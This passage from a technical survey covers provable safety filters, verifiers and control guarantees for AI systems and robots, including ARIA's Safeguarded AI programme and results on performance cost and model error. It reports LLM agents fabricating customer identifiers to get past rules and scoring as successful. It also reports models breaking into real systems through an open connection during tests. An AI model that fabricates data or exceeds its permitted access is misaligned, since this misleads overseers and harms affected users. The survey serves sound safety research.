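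Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. A trained black-box simulator is a level 1 world model, and a world model reaches level 4 if someone has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Specifications range from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every context. For verifiers, ad hoc testing is at level 1, and only levels 8 to 10 provide strong guarantees. Level 8 requires a known limit on how much the tests leave uncovered, level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check.

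The three frameworks are compatible. In Bajcsy and Fisac's filter, the AI system's predictions and B(z) form the world model, ℓ provides the specification, and the check on the fallback policy is the verifier. Perrier's stack could record which layer each component belongs to and what it assumes about the others. But a filter built from today's language models would start low on these scales. Its world model would be level 1, and its specification would be level 2 if a language model interprets a written definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues would prefer world models that people can inspect, such as programs written by a language model and audited by experts.

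Engineers already combine a model, a specification and a proof in narrow applications such as collision avoidance. Dalrymple and colleagues only outline what each component might contain for household robots and medical advice.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple launched and first directed. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings while being checked by a *gatekeeper*, a system that tests the AI against mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. Nine research teams were working on applications in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded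 ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025, it cancelled a track to develop specialised AI for producing the guarantees. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for modelling and proof.

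ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the original plan's assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

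As of December 2026, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include code used on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. The first-round projects on physical systems are continuing to their scheduled end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

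The programme still includes control theory. The revised plan includes barrier functions among its certificates and covers systems built like Simplex. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists active work at the University of Birmingham on *supermartingales*, which serve as Lyapunov functions for random systems. A supermartingale is a function whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. If it is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and starts at 0.05, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%.

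The best evidence so far comes from ordinary software. In her letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann cites verified flight-control software, developed with US defence funding between 2012 and 2017, that expert attackers could not break. Such work used to be extremely slow. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. These results make the programme's new focus plausible, but none of them guarantees anything about a general-purpose AI system.

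### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover, but it ruled out only certain software faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit and can include its own uncertainty. This is a fair answer, but it means the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is.

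Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless could require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also considers such modelling far beyond current science. A commenter on Dickson's post replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested something narrower, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is much more feasible, but a list of known pathogens does not protect against a new one. Dickson was also responding to a broader goal in the same paper, to limit the risk of harmful applications.

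Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that nobody can inspect. The group acknowledges that for human behaviour there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They propose modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, as Bajcsy and Fisac do, and proving that an action is safe under all of them. Fewer actions will pass this test as the set grows.

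Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. Dickson points out that mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that physics alone is not enough, and propose inferring the missing facts from observations while allowing cautiously for uncertainty. A proof doesn't need the exact state if it covers every state consistent with the measurements. The car's filter, for example, can assume the highest speed consistent with its sensor readings. But for a human body, the range of possible states may be too wide for any useful proof.

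Perrier addresses a related objection, that language models are too large and nonlinear for control theory. Perrier replies that robust and stochastic control were designed for uncertain systems and that practical controllers use approximations. These methods still need some description of the uncertainty, and Du and Chan found that this description is missing for language models.

Dickson doubted that AI would help much before superintelligence. Dickson accepted that it would help with proofs, but was mainly concerned with modelling and specification. AI has already made progress on proofs. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications in which off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one proof language, but only 44% and 27% in two others. Ammann agrees that it is still hard to get the specification and assumptions right for a real system.

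Another objection is that an AI system may exploit any gap between the specification and what people meant. Both Perrier and Dalrymple et al. reply that other approaches have this problem too. Dalrymple et al. add that a safety specification, unlike an open-ended reward, can be completely satisfied, so the system has no incentive to keep optimising after that. This helps with over-optimisation, but not with requirements missing from the specification.

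Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software, but argues that this can't replace safety work on general AI, partly because developers who did only this would be uncompetitive. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes changing the rules of the competition by making it illegal to build human-level general AI without quantitative safety bounds, much as it is for companies to sell drugs without them. To show that proofs about learned systems are possible, he describes a program that extracted an addition algorithm from a neural network, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved it correct for all numbers. He calls this a toy example, and addition has an exact specification, which most of a language model's tasks lack.

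Finally, someone who receives a valid proof may not know whether it describes the machine in front of them. The problem is worse for a chatbot on a distant server, whose operator could send a proof about a different model. Dickson concludes that guarantees would require continual physical inspections, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that it could no longer be authenticated as the verified machine. Ammann lists the link between a proof and the system it describes among the programme's open problems.

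## Does enforcing constraints reduce performance?

Companies are more likely to accept a safety filter if it reduces performance only slightly. A filter need not reduce performance much, although many researchers expect it to, because it stops a learning controller from trying some actions and overrules it afterwards. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a controller that trains and runs behind a filter eventually performs as well as the best controller that never breaks the constraint.

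The performance of a system with a safety filter is compared with that of the best *safe* controller. A car that must never hit anything will sometimes arrive later than one that is allowed to hit things, but that delay applies to any safe driver. The dispute is about whether the filter reduces performance further.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the system to avoid a set of failure states forever with probability one. A limit on average cost would not guarantee this. Every run starts inside the largest safe set.

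The filter must be least restrictive, meaning it replaces only actions that might take the system out of the largest safe set. It can use any safe replacement.

The learning program also treats the filter as part of the environment. It records the action it proposed, the reward and the next state, but not whether the filter replaced that action. If it proposes to accelerate and the filter brakes instead, it learns that proposing to accelerate slows the car down in that state.

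Three results follow. Every training run is safe. An algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in the filtered environment, which is itself a Markov decision process, as long as the algorithm still explores enough. If training gets within ε of the best value in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within ε of the value of the best safe policy.

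### A robot at the edge of a cliff

Suppose a robot picks fruit near a cliff. On the path, it can pick fruit, which earns 1 point per step, or walk to the edge, which earns no points. At the edge, it can pick fruit for 2 points per step, step back for no points, or lunge at a large fruit. The lunge earns 30 points, but the robot falls off the cliff and the run ends. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

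The best safe policy is to walk to the edge and pick there forever. This is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points from the edge and 0.9 × 20 = 18 points from the path, one step earlier.

A filter now turns every lunge into a step back. At the edge, picking is still worth 20, while stepping back and lunging are both worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. The filtered lunge duplicates an action the robot already had, so it cannot change the best value. The best policy in the filtered environment therefore still earns 18 points from the path.

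The general proof works the same way. A least-restrictive filter leaves every safe action available and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. In each state, the best value over all filtered actions therefore equals the best value over the safe actions. This means the filtered problem and the problem restricted to safe actions have the same equations for the optimal values. Discounting ensures that these equations have only one solution, so the optimal values are the same in both problems.

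Without the constraint, the robot, starting from the path, would walk to the edge and lunge, which is worth 27 points. The constraint lowers this by nine points, and the filter doesn't lower it any further.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, the robot drives to a target inside a square wall without touching any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it gets more reward the faster it drives around a circle, but it must not cross the surrounding wall.

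The robot has at least 40 sensor readings, too many to compute the largest safe set, so the researchers trained a fallback policy and a value function instead. They tested two filters. The first checks only the learned value. The second simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action if the robot would come safely to a stop. They compared the filters with soft actor-critic, an ordinary learning algorithm whose runs ended at the first violation, and with Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits the average cost. Each method had five training runs, of 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

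| Method | Violations during training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that simulates | None | As good as soft actor-critic or better on Goal, highest on Circle |
| Filter that checks the value | Some, but fewer than without a filter | As good as soft actor-critic or better |
| Soft actor-critic | Most on Circle, second most on Goal | Similar to the value filter on Circle |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower, though it caught up on Goal with longer training |

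The simulating filter also sped up learning on Circle, probably because the robot wasted no time on driving into walls.

These counts exclude the fallback policy's training, which took two million steps, 20 times the budget for the Goal task, though developers can reuse the filter for other tasks with the same robot and failure states. The simulating filter also benefited because the robot is safe once it stops. Neither filter was exactly least restrictive, so the experiments mainly show that an approximate filter can be good enough on these two tasks.

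In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied the same theorem to a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom that had to keep clear of a person. In a simulated walking task, the filtered robot had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered policy's return. The 3% loss may come from the constraint itself, since the unfiltered policy did not have to avoid the person. After a strong push, the filtered robot stops balancing and falls away from the person, so a constraint can greatly reduce performance even if the filter causes no further loss. Zhang and colleagues note that their learned filter only approximates the one in the theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee their controller's performance.

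### Filters that are too strict

For most systems with more than about six state variables, nobody can compute the largest safe set, so engineers use a smaller one. If the fruit-picking robot's filter keeps it away from the edge altogether, the robot is just as safe, but its best option is to pick on the path, which is worth 10 points instead of 18. A small α similarly made the car brake earlier than it had to.

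The loss depends on where the rewards are. If fruit at the edge were worth no more than fruit on the path, the stricter filter would not reduce performance. One way to limit the loss, described in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to penalise large corrections while training the filter itself.

### Slow or misdirected learning

The theorem describes only the end result of training, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work. Action aliasing is a known obstacle that can stall training through a projection. Markgraf and colleagues show how it affects algorithms that improve their policy with a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each action. All the requests that the filter maps to one action have the same value, so a perfect critic is flat across them and gives no direction for improvement. A less accurate critic can help because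 its errors give its estimates some slope across those requests.

Penalising corrections helps, and in principle it doesn't lower the best achievable reward, because a policy can choose the safe action directly and avoid the penalty. In Markgraf and colleagues' tests, however, larger penalty weights made one algorithm perform much worse on a pendulum task. In a navigation task where the best route ran close to obstacles, every form of penalty slightly reduced a randomised policy's performance.

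### Chattering

The theorem also requires the controller to train with the filter in place. Suppose the fruit-picking robot trained without the filter and learned to walk to the edge and lunge. If the filter is then added, the robot walks to the edge, tries to lunge, steps back, and walks to the edge again. It never falls, but it never earns a point either, even though the same filter did not reduce performance when the robot trained with it.

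This is an extreme case of the chattering that filters can cause near a boundary. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig measured chattering on a small drone in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023). The drone swung back and forth by an average of 16.3 cm when their predictive filter minimised only the next correction. When they made the filter minimise the total of the next ten corrections, using a simulation of what the controller would request, it intervened earlier and the swing shrank to 3.6 cm.

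Chattering can also weaken the safety guarantee. Rapidly changing commands may take the drone outside the conditions in which engineers measured its behaviour, and the filter's model may then be wrong by more than the proof allows.

Training with the filter addresses the cause of the performance loss. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found that a drone trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and performed better. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that robot policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides if the same filter is present in training and in use. The filter still has to stay on after training because the policy alone does not have the guarantee, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes.

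For some robots, training with the filter is not enough. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) studied TWIST2 and SONIC, two neural network controllers that make a humanoid follow a prescribed motion. They trained each controller further in five ways and tested it in simulation near obstacles. The filter was on in every test, but it relaxed its constraints when it could not satisfy them all, so violations still occurred.

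| Further training | TWIST2: time in violation | TWIST2: tracking error | SONIC: time in violation | SONIC: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.8% | 4.1 cm | 20.5% | 7.1 cm |
| Filter | 19.3% | 3.8 cm | 14.2% | 12.6 cm |
| Filter and penalties | 15.5% | 5.5 cm | 13.4% | 13.6 cm |
| Filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 3.5 cm | 12.4% | 12.5 cm |
| All three | 1.7% | 4.3 cm | 11.3% | 13.1 cm |

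For TWIST2, the largest improvement came from giving the controller information about how close the nearest constraint was and which actions would violate it. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the policy observes the state. Without information about the obstacle, a controller cannot distinguish places where a command works from places where the same command fails. Oh and colleagues' robot didn't need this extra information because its sensors already detected the walls and pillars.

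SONIC tracked its motions much less accurately after training with the filter. Some error is unavoidable, because a few of the prescribed motions pass through obstacles, but that applies to both controllers. Mohnot and colleagues suspect that SONIC is less accurate because it gets no feedback about its position in the room, but they have not tested this.

In another experiment, a real robot reached towards a basketball that it was not supposed to touch. When the TWIST2 controller had been trained without the filter, the robot thrashed so violently that operators stopped five of ten trials. After training with all three additions, they stopped none. Operators stopped no trials of SONIC with either form of training. The additions reduced SONIC's time in violation from 7.6% to 5.2%, but increased its tracking error from 5.5 to 12.2 cm.

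### The verifier tax

One result for language-model agents looks worse, but it comes from a single study. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that in most settings agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule, even though a verifier stopped 94% of the unsafe actions. The survey calls this the *verifier tax* and attributes it to agents finding other unsafe routes. It also warns that the finding needs replication.

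The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to the extra conversation and computing that checks require. Two open language models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, acted as customer service agents for an airline and a shop in τ-bench, a simulated test environment. The table compares two versions of the agent. In the basic version, the agent's actions took effect immediately. In the other, the same model also planned each step and, with separate instructions, served as a verifier that could send an action back up to three times.

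| Model and setting | Tasks completed, without → with verifier | Completed safely | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| 20 billion parameters, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| 9 billion parameters, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| 9 billion parameters, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times |

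The verifier made little difference to how many tasks the agents completed. Safe completions were at least as rare without it, so it can't be why they were rare. Its clear drawback was the extra computing it required, although some of the additional tokens were used for planning.

Agents also completed tasks almost as often when the verifier blocked an action. Across the versions with a verifier, they completed 18.7% of tasks when it rejected at least one action and nothing else went wrong, compared with 21.3% when there were no rejections or errors. In one airline task, the verifier blocked a flight change because the agent hadn't checked the customer's identity. The agent then asked for identification and finished the task safely.

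In most of the shop's violations, the agent instead made up an identifier, such as a customer or order number. This happened in 93.7% of the larger model's runs there. When one customer hesitated to share personal details, an agent without a verifier looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The system accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. A verifier might not have helped, because it was instructed to approve every search for a customer's identity. The verifier caught 94% of the same model's rule-breaking proposals in the shop, which is hard to reconcile with so many made-up identifiers unless the two figures count different violations.

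Sah and colleagues propose an ordinary software check that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. They leave open whether much larger models would recover differently from rejections.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that a verifier improved safety by 28.2% on average while the agents remained about as helpful. Baheri and Wei's file-system shield raised one small model's success rate.

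### Measuring the cost for a particular system

A developer can separate these costs by measuring the same system in several configurations. For the fruit-picking robot, starting on the path, the results would be:

| Configuration | Points |
|---|---|
| Trained and run without a filter | 27 |
| Trained without a filter, run with one | 0 |
| Trained and run with a least-restrictive filter | 18 |
| Trained and run with a filter that forbids the edge | 10 |

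If performance is poor when the filter is added after training but recovers when the system trains with it, the mismatch caused the problem, not the constraint. Excess strictness is harder to detect because nobody knows the equivalent of the 18 points for a real system. A developer could compute the largest safe set for a simplified version with few variables and see how much the practical filter loses there. The developer could also loosen the filter gradually in simulation. If the reward rises before violations do, the filter was too strict.

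Studies should report a violation rate with each performance result, since a filter that lets harm through will seem to reduce performance very little. For agents, they should count the tasks completed safely, as Sah and colleagues did, and also how many of the blocked actions were harmless. The resources used for training should include those used to train the filter.

None of these studies reports the full set of comparisons. Oh and colleagues did not test adding their filter after training. In their main comparison, Mohnot and colleagues always tested with the filter on, so the comparison does not show how well the robots would have tracked their motions without it. Sah and colleagues did not train their agents with the verifier, so their results do not show whether agents could learn to work within its rules.

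## Do the guarantees survive errors in the model?

A proof about the car holds only if its brakes match the model. Suppose the model assumes the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s², but they manage only 4 m/s². If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the filter waits until it is 40 metres from the wall to brake, the car needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

Other methods also rely on such premises. A learned harm score is a model of harm, and the facts that the Markov test checks are a model of an agent's situation. Premises about the environment can also be false. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The test prompts had ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

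### Planning for the worst error

The oldest way to handle model error is to assume a limit on it and plan for the worst case within that limit. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) formalizes this for a barrier function h. In every safe state, some admissible control must satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh for every disturbance in the allowed set.

Suppose the car's real deceleration may fall short of the command by up to 1 m/s². If the designer keeps the old margin h = d − v²/(2 × 5) and tightens the condition to allow for the shortfall, the filter must request 6 m/s² at the boundary, which the brakes can't deliver. The safe set itself has to shrink. With h = d − v²/(2 × 4), the condition becomes

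u ≤ −5 + 4αh/v,

which full braking always satisfies. The car must now start braking at 50 metres instead of 40, even if its brakes turn out to be perfect. If the shortfall could be as much as 3 m/s², it would have to start at 100 metres.

*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) compares a filter that assumes the worst-case disturbance with an adaptive filter that estimates the disturbance during operation. In one simulation, the worst-case filter kept the system at least 0.42 metres from an obstacle, while the adaptive filter let it come within 0.04 metres. In another test, a drone using the worst-case filter could not complete its mission because the filter allowed for wind strong enough to push the drone into the walls. The adaptive filter also needs a limit on the disturbance, but overestimating that limit makes the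 filter more cautious only at first.

A small α can provide some protection by accident. With α = 0.5, the original filter never commands more than about 3.7 m/s² of braking, so it makes no difference if the brakes can deliver at most 4 m/s². With α = 1, it commands up to 4.7 m/s², and the car with those brakes hits the wall at almost 5 m/s. Neither setting would prevent a crash if the brakes delivered only 3 m/s².

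### Learning the worst case in a simulator

Subtracting a fixed margin is often more cautious than necessary, because the worst disturbance in one state may be harmless in another. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a safety value function against a second network that learns to cause failures. The function takes the state, the action and the disturbance as inputs, so the filter needs no equations of motion while it runs. In theory, the exact function gives the largest safe set, as in reachability analysis.

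A learned approximation of the gradual filter was tested on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, far too many for a grid. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials against a learned adversary, compared with 38% of trials with a filter that switches abruptly to a backup controller and 16% with no filter. The gradual filter probably did better because it intervenes earlier, which leaves more room for errors in the learned values.

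Fifty trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%, at 95% confidence. The adversary may also have missed the worst disturbance, and the real robot may differ from the simulator in ways the designers did not allow for.

### Learning a filter without a model, then checking it

A filter can learn which actions are safe from trial and error alone. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, train a network Q(x, u) that is zero or less when action u is safe in state x. They then verify two conditions:

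- If Q(x, u) ≤ 0, state x breaks no constraint.
- If Q(x, u) ≤ 0, some action u′ satisfies Q(f(x, u), u′) ≤ 0 in the next state.

The second condition contains f, the model of the plant. The filter runs without a model, but its proof depends on one.

Li and colleagues verified filters for four simulated systems: an object pushed along a line, the same object in a plane, a unicycle and a simple robot arm. Before verification, the networks classified parts of the forbidden regions as safe. Retraining on counterexamples corrected this but shrank an ordinary network's safe set until nothing verifiable remained. They avoided this by processing the state and the action in separate branches and multiplying the results, which matches how a control input affects a barrier function. Their networks had only 2,560 parameters.

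*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps the quadratic program of a predictive filter but learns its constraints by reinforcement learning. The filter allowed no violations in simulations of a pushed object, four water tanks and a pole balanced on a cart. In the pole simulation with the heaviest noise, a plain neural network filter allowed violations in 9.56% of steps, and the solver of a conventional predictive filter could not find a solution.

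Yin and colleagues' safety theorem covers linear systems, so it does not apply to the pole on its cart, which is nonlinear. Checking the theorem's condition requires the exact matrices that describe the plant. The theorem also assumes that the program solves each optimisation completely, whereas the fast version stops after a fixed number of steps, such as ten. They report simulations for the three systems but no completed certificates, and leave uncertain models to future work.

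Learning can also introduce errors about what counts as safe. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) infer the unsafe states from what an expert avoids. With the resulting safety filter, their simulated drone crashed in 17.1% of runs, compared with 1.5% when they trained the same kind of filter with correct safety labels. Both filters used the correct equations of motion.

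### Setting the margin from measured errors

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose engineers drive the car 99 times and record the largest error in the predicted deceleration during each run. They use the 95th smallest of these errors as the margin. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the margin.

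This works for errors of any size or pattern, but the runs must be *exchangeable*. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) informally describes exchangeability as the distribution staying the same across environments and over time.

A filter breaks this condition as soon as it uses the margin, because it changes how the car is driven. Suppose the 99 runs had a cautious driver who never braked harder than 3 m/s², and the brakes deliver exactly what is requested up to their limit of 4 m/s². The runs would correctly show no error, so the margin would be zero. The filter would then delay braking until the last moment and request 5 m/s². The brakes would deliver only 4 m/s², an error of 1 m/s² in every emergency stop.

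Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct a case where a calibrated filter makes a safe system unsafe. The state x must stay at zero or above. The model is dx/dt = u, but the real system follows

dx/dt = −(1 + x)u,

so a positive control lowers x instead of raising it. During calibration, the controller always uses u = −0.3, which moves x away from the boundary, and every run is safe. The measured model error gives a margin of about 1.34 at the 90% level. With this margin and α = 0.5, the filter requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. It pushes hard in the wrong direction, and every run leaves the safe set within about 1.2 seconds. The model error also starts above 2.5 in every run, so the margin never covers it. A larger margin would only make the filter push harder.

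Their remedy is to change the controller in small steps and collect new data after each one. The next margin must cover the errors just measured plus the most that the change of controller could add. Suppose the current margin is 1, the measured errors call for 0.6, and changing the margin by some amount can raise the error by at most 0.2 times that amount. The smallest valid new margin r satisfies

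r = 0.6 + 0.2(1 − r),

which gives 0.67. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) used this kind of correction for planning in environments that react to the controller, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to groups of agents.

The factor of 0.2 itself depends on assumptions about the unknown plant. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate it from limits on how sharply the plant, the model and the controller can respond to changes, and it grows exponentially with the length of the run. Engineers can instead estimate it from data, with some loss of confidence. They can also give more weight to past runs that resemble the new controller's behaviour, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate when there are many variables.

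### Why calibrated margins failed in a learning system

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how large this problem is in practice. They used a *Koopman model*, which describes the state with many extra features, chosen so that the motion becomes approximately linear in them. This keeps the filter's quadratic program small. Kushwaha and Biron set each margin to cover 95% of the model's errors on data from one controller, then checked how often it covered the model's errors on data from other controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

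The table gives the median coverage for drones and two simulated running robots. The controller that collected the data added very little random variation to its actions for the first column and much more for the second.

| Task | Little variation | More variation |
|---|---|---|
| Drone in a plane, hovering | 72% | 96% |
| Drone in a plane, following a path | 54% | 88% |
| Drone in 3D, hovering | 80% | 96% |
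| Drone in 3D, following a path | 31% | 93% |
| Walker | 23% | 64% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 53% |

For one drone controller, coverage was only 3%. This happened because a good controller nearly always takes the same action in the same state, so the data could not separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state. The fitted model of the 3D drone had the wrong sign for one of the four motors, like the model in the constructed example, but it still predicted well for the controller that had collected the data.

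Recalibrating the margin without improving the model restored the coverage, but made the margins 5 to 13 times as large. For the altitude limits, the larger margins used up so much of the motors' power that the filter often could no longer satisfy its constraints. Varying the actions fixed the model for the drones but not for the running robots, whose feet repeatedly hit the ground in ways that the chosen features describe poorly.

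The first version of this study, from May 2026, claimed formal safety at every step with no loss of performance. Kushwaha and Biron later audited it, repeated every experiment and withdrew the claim, along with theorems that assumed exchangeable data.

### Testing the whole loop

Kushwaha and Biron replaced those theorems with a direct test of the finished system. The engineer fixes the controller and lists a few margins in advance, from largest to smallest. The system runs 300 new episodes with each margin in turn, and a margin passes if at most eight of its episodes are unsafe. Testing stops at the first failure. The last margin that passed has a risk of at most 5% per episode, with 95% confidence. Testing several margins doesn't weaken this result, because a margin can be wrongly certified only if the first one with a risk above 5% passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

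The test needs no assumption about the model because it counts actual failures. It certified 68 of 80 controllers trained with the filter, and none of the 68 exceeded the 5% limit in 200 further episodes. Of 120 controllers trained in other ways, 78 passed without a filter and 114 passed after the researchers added one.

For the walker, the certified margins reduced unsafe episodes from 80% to 0.1%. They also reduced the average return from 2,546 to 318, mostly because the robot moved slowly.

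A certificate of this kind covers only the conditions in the test. When the researchers made the 3D drone 5% heavier, it sank below its minimum altitude in every episode, even when the filter had the exact equations for the drone's normal weight. The motors could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of their spare thrust.

Including such changes in the test helps. When each episode randomly used normal conditions or one of five disturbances, 19 of 20 drone controllers still received a certificate, although up to 16% of the 3D drone's heavy episodes remained unsafe. The average risk over six equally likely conditions can be 5% even if one of them has a 30% risk, provided the other five have none.

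### Adjusting the margin while the system runs

A fixed certificate also ends when the controller or the environment changes. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the margin at every step instead. Their filter predicts a lower limit on the next state's learned safety value and then checks whether the prediction held. The method, *adaptive conformal inference*, updates the permitted miss rate m by

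mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + λ(target − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the value fell below the limit and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers m by 0.04 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.01, so the two balance when one prediction in five fails. A lower m means a larger margin. Starting from 0.2, about five misses in a row bring m to zero, and the filter hands control to its backup controller.

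This method does not need exchangeable data, but it guarantees only the long-run average miss rate. With these settings, the miss rate over 1,000 steps is within 1.7 percentage points of the target. Over 20 steps, the bound is 85 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. A car at 20 m/s that makes ten decisions a second travels ten metres during five misses. Huriot and colleagues therefore call the guarantee soft.

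The filter was tested on a simulated car that uses camera images to reach goals among obstacles. A violation here means a step on which the learned safety value is negative, not a collision.

| Filter | Violations per 1,000 steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, target 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, target 0.2 | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, target 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

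The adaptive filter reduced violations by 61% to 86% compared with the fixed threshold. The car reached fewer goals with the adaptive filter in three of the five settings tested, but it lost most of its unfiltered performance with either filter. The backup controller is also learned, and nobody has proved that it is safe.

### What would justify trusting a model

A low average error on past data is weak evidence that the guarantee holds, because errors matter most near the boundary of the safe set. Kushwaha and Biron's drones spent at most 3% of their steps close enough to a limit for the margin to matter, and they were safe even where the margin's coverage was imperfect. The walker spent 69% of its steps that close, and HalfCheetah 99%. Engineers should therefore measure the error near the boundary, with the filter on and with actions as strong as the filter may request. For the car, this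 means measuring it during emergency stops at full braking.

Data alone can't justify a worst-case limit. A brake test on the most slippery road the car may use can support a limit of 4 m/s², provided that something keeps the car off worse roads. A limit based only on past driving can fail the first time the road is icy.

The number of test runs should match the risk. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, and any change to the controller means starting again. Testing to aviation's standard of one failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours.

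The system should also keep checking its model during operation, early enough to act on the result. A car that brakes hard for a moment 100 metres from the wall can measure that its brakes deliver only 4 m/s² and still stop in time. If it first brakes hard at 40 metres, it gets that measurement too late to stop before the wall.

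## Which behavioural requirements can be enforced at all?

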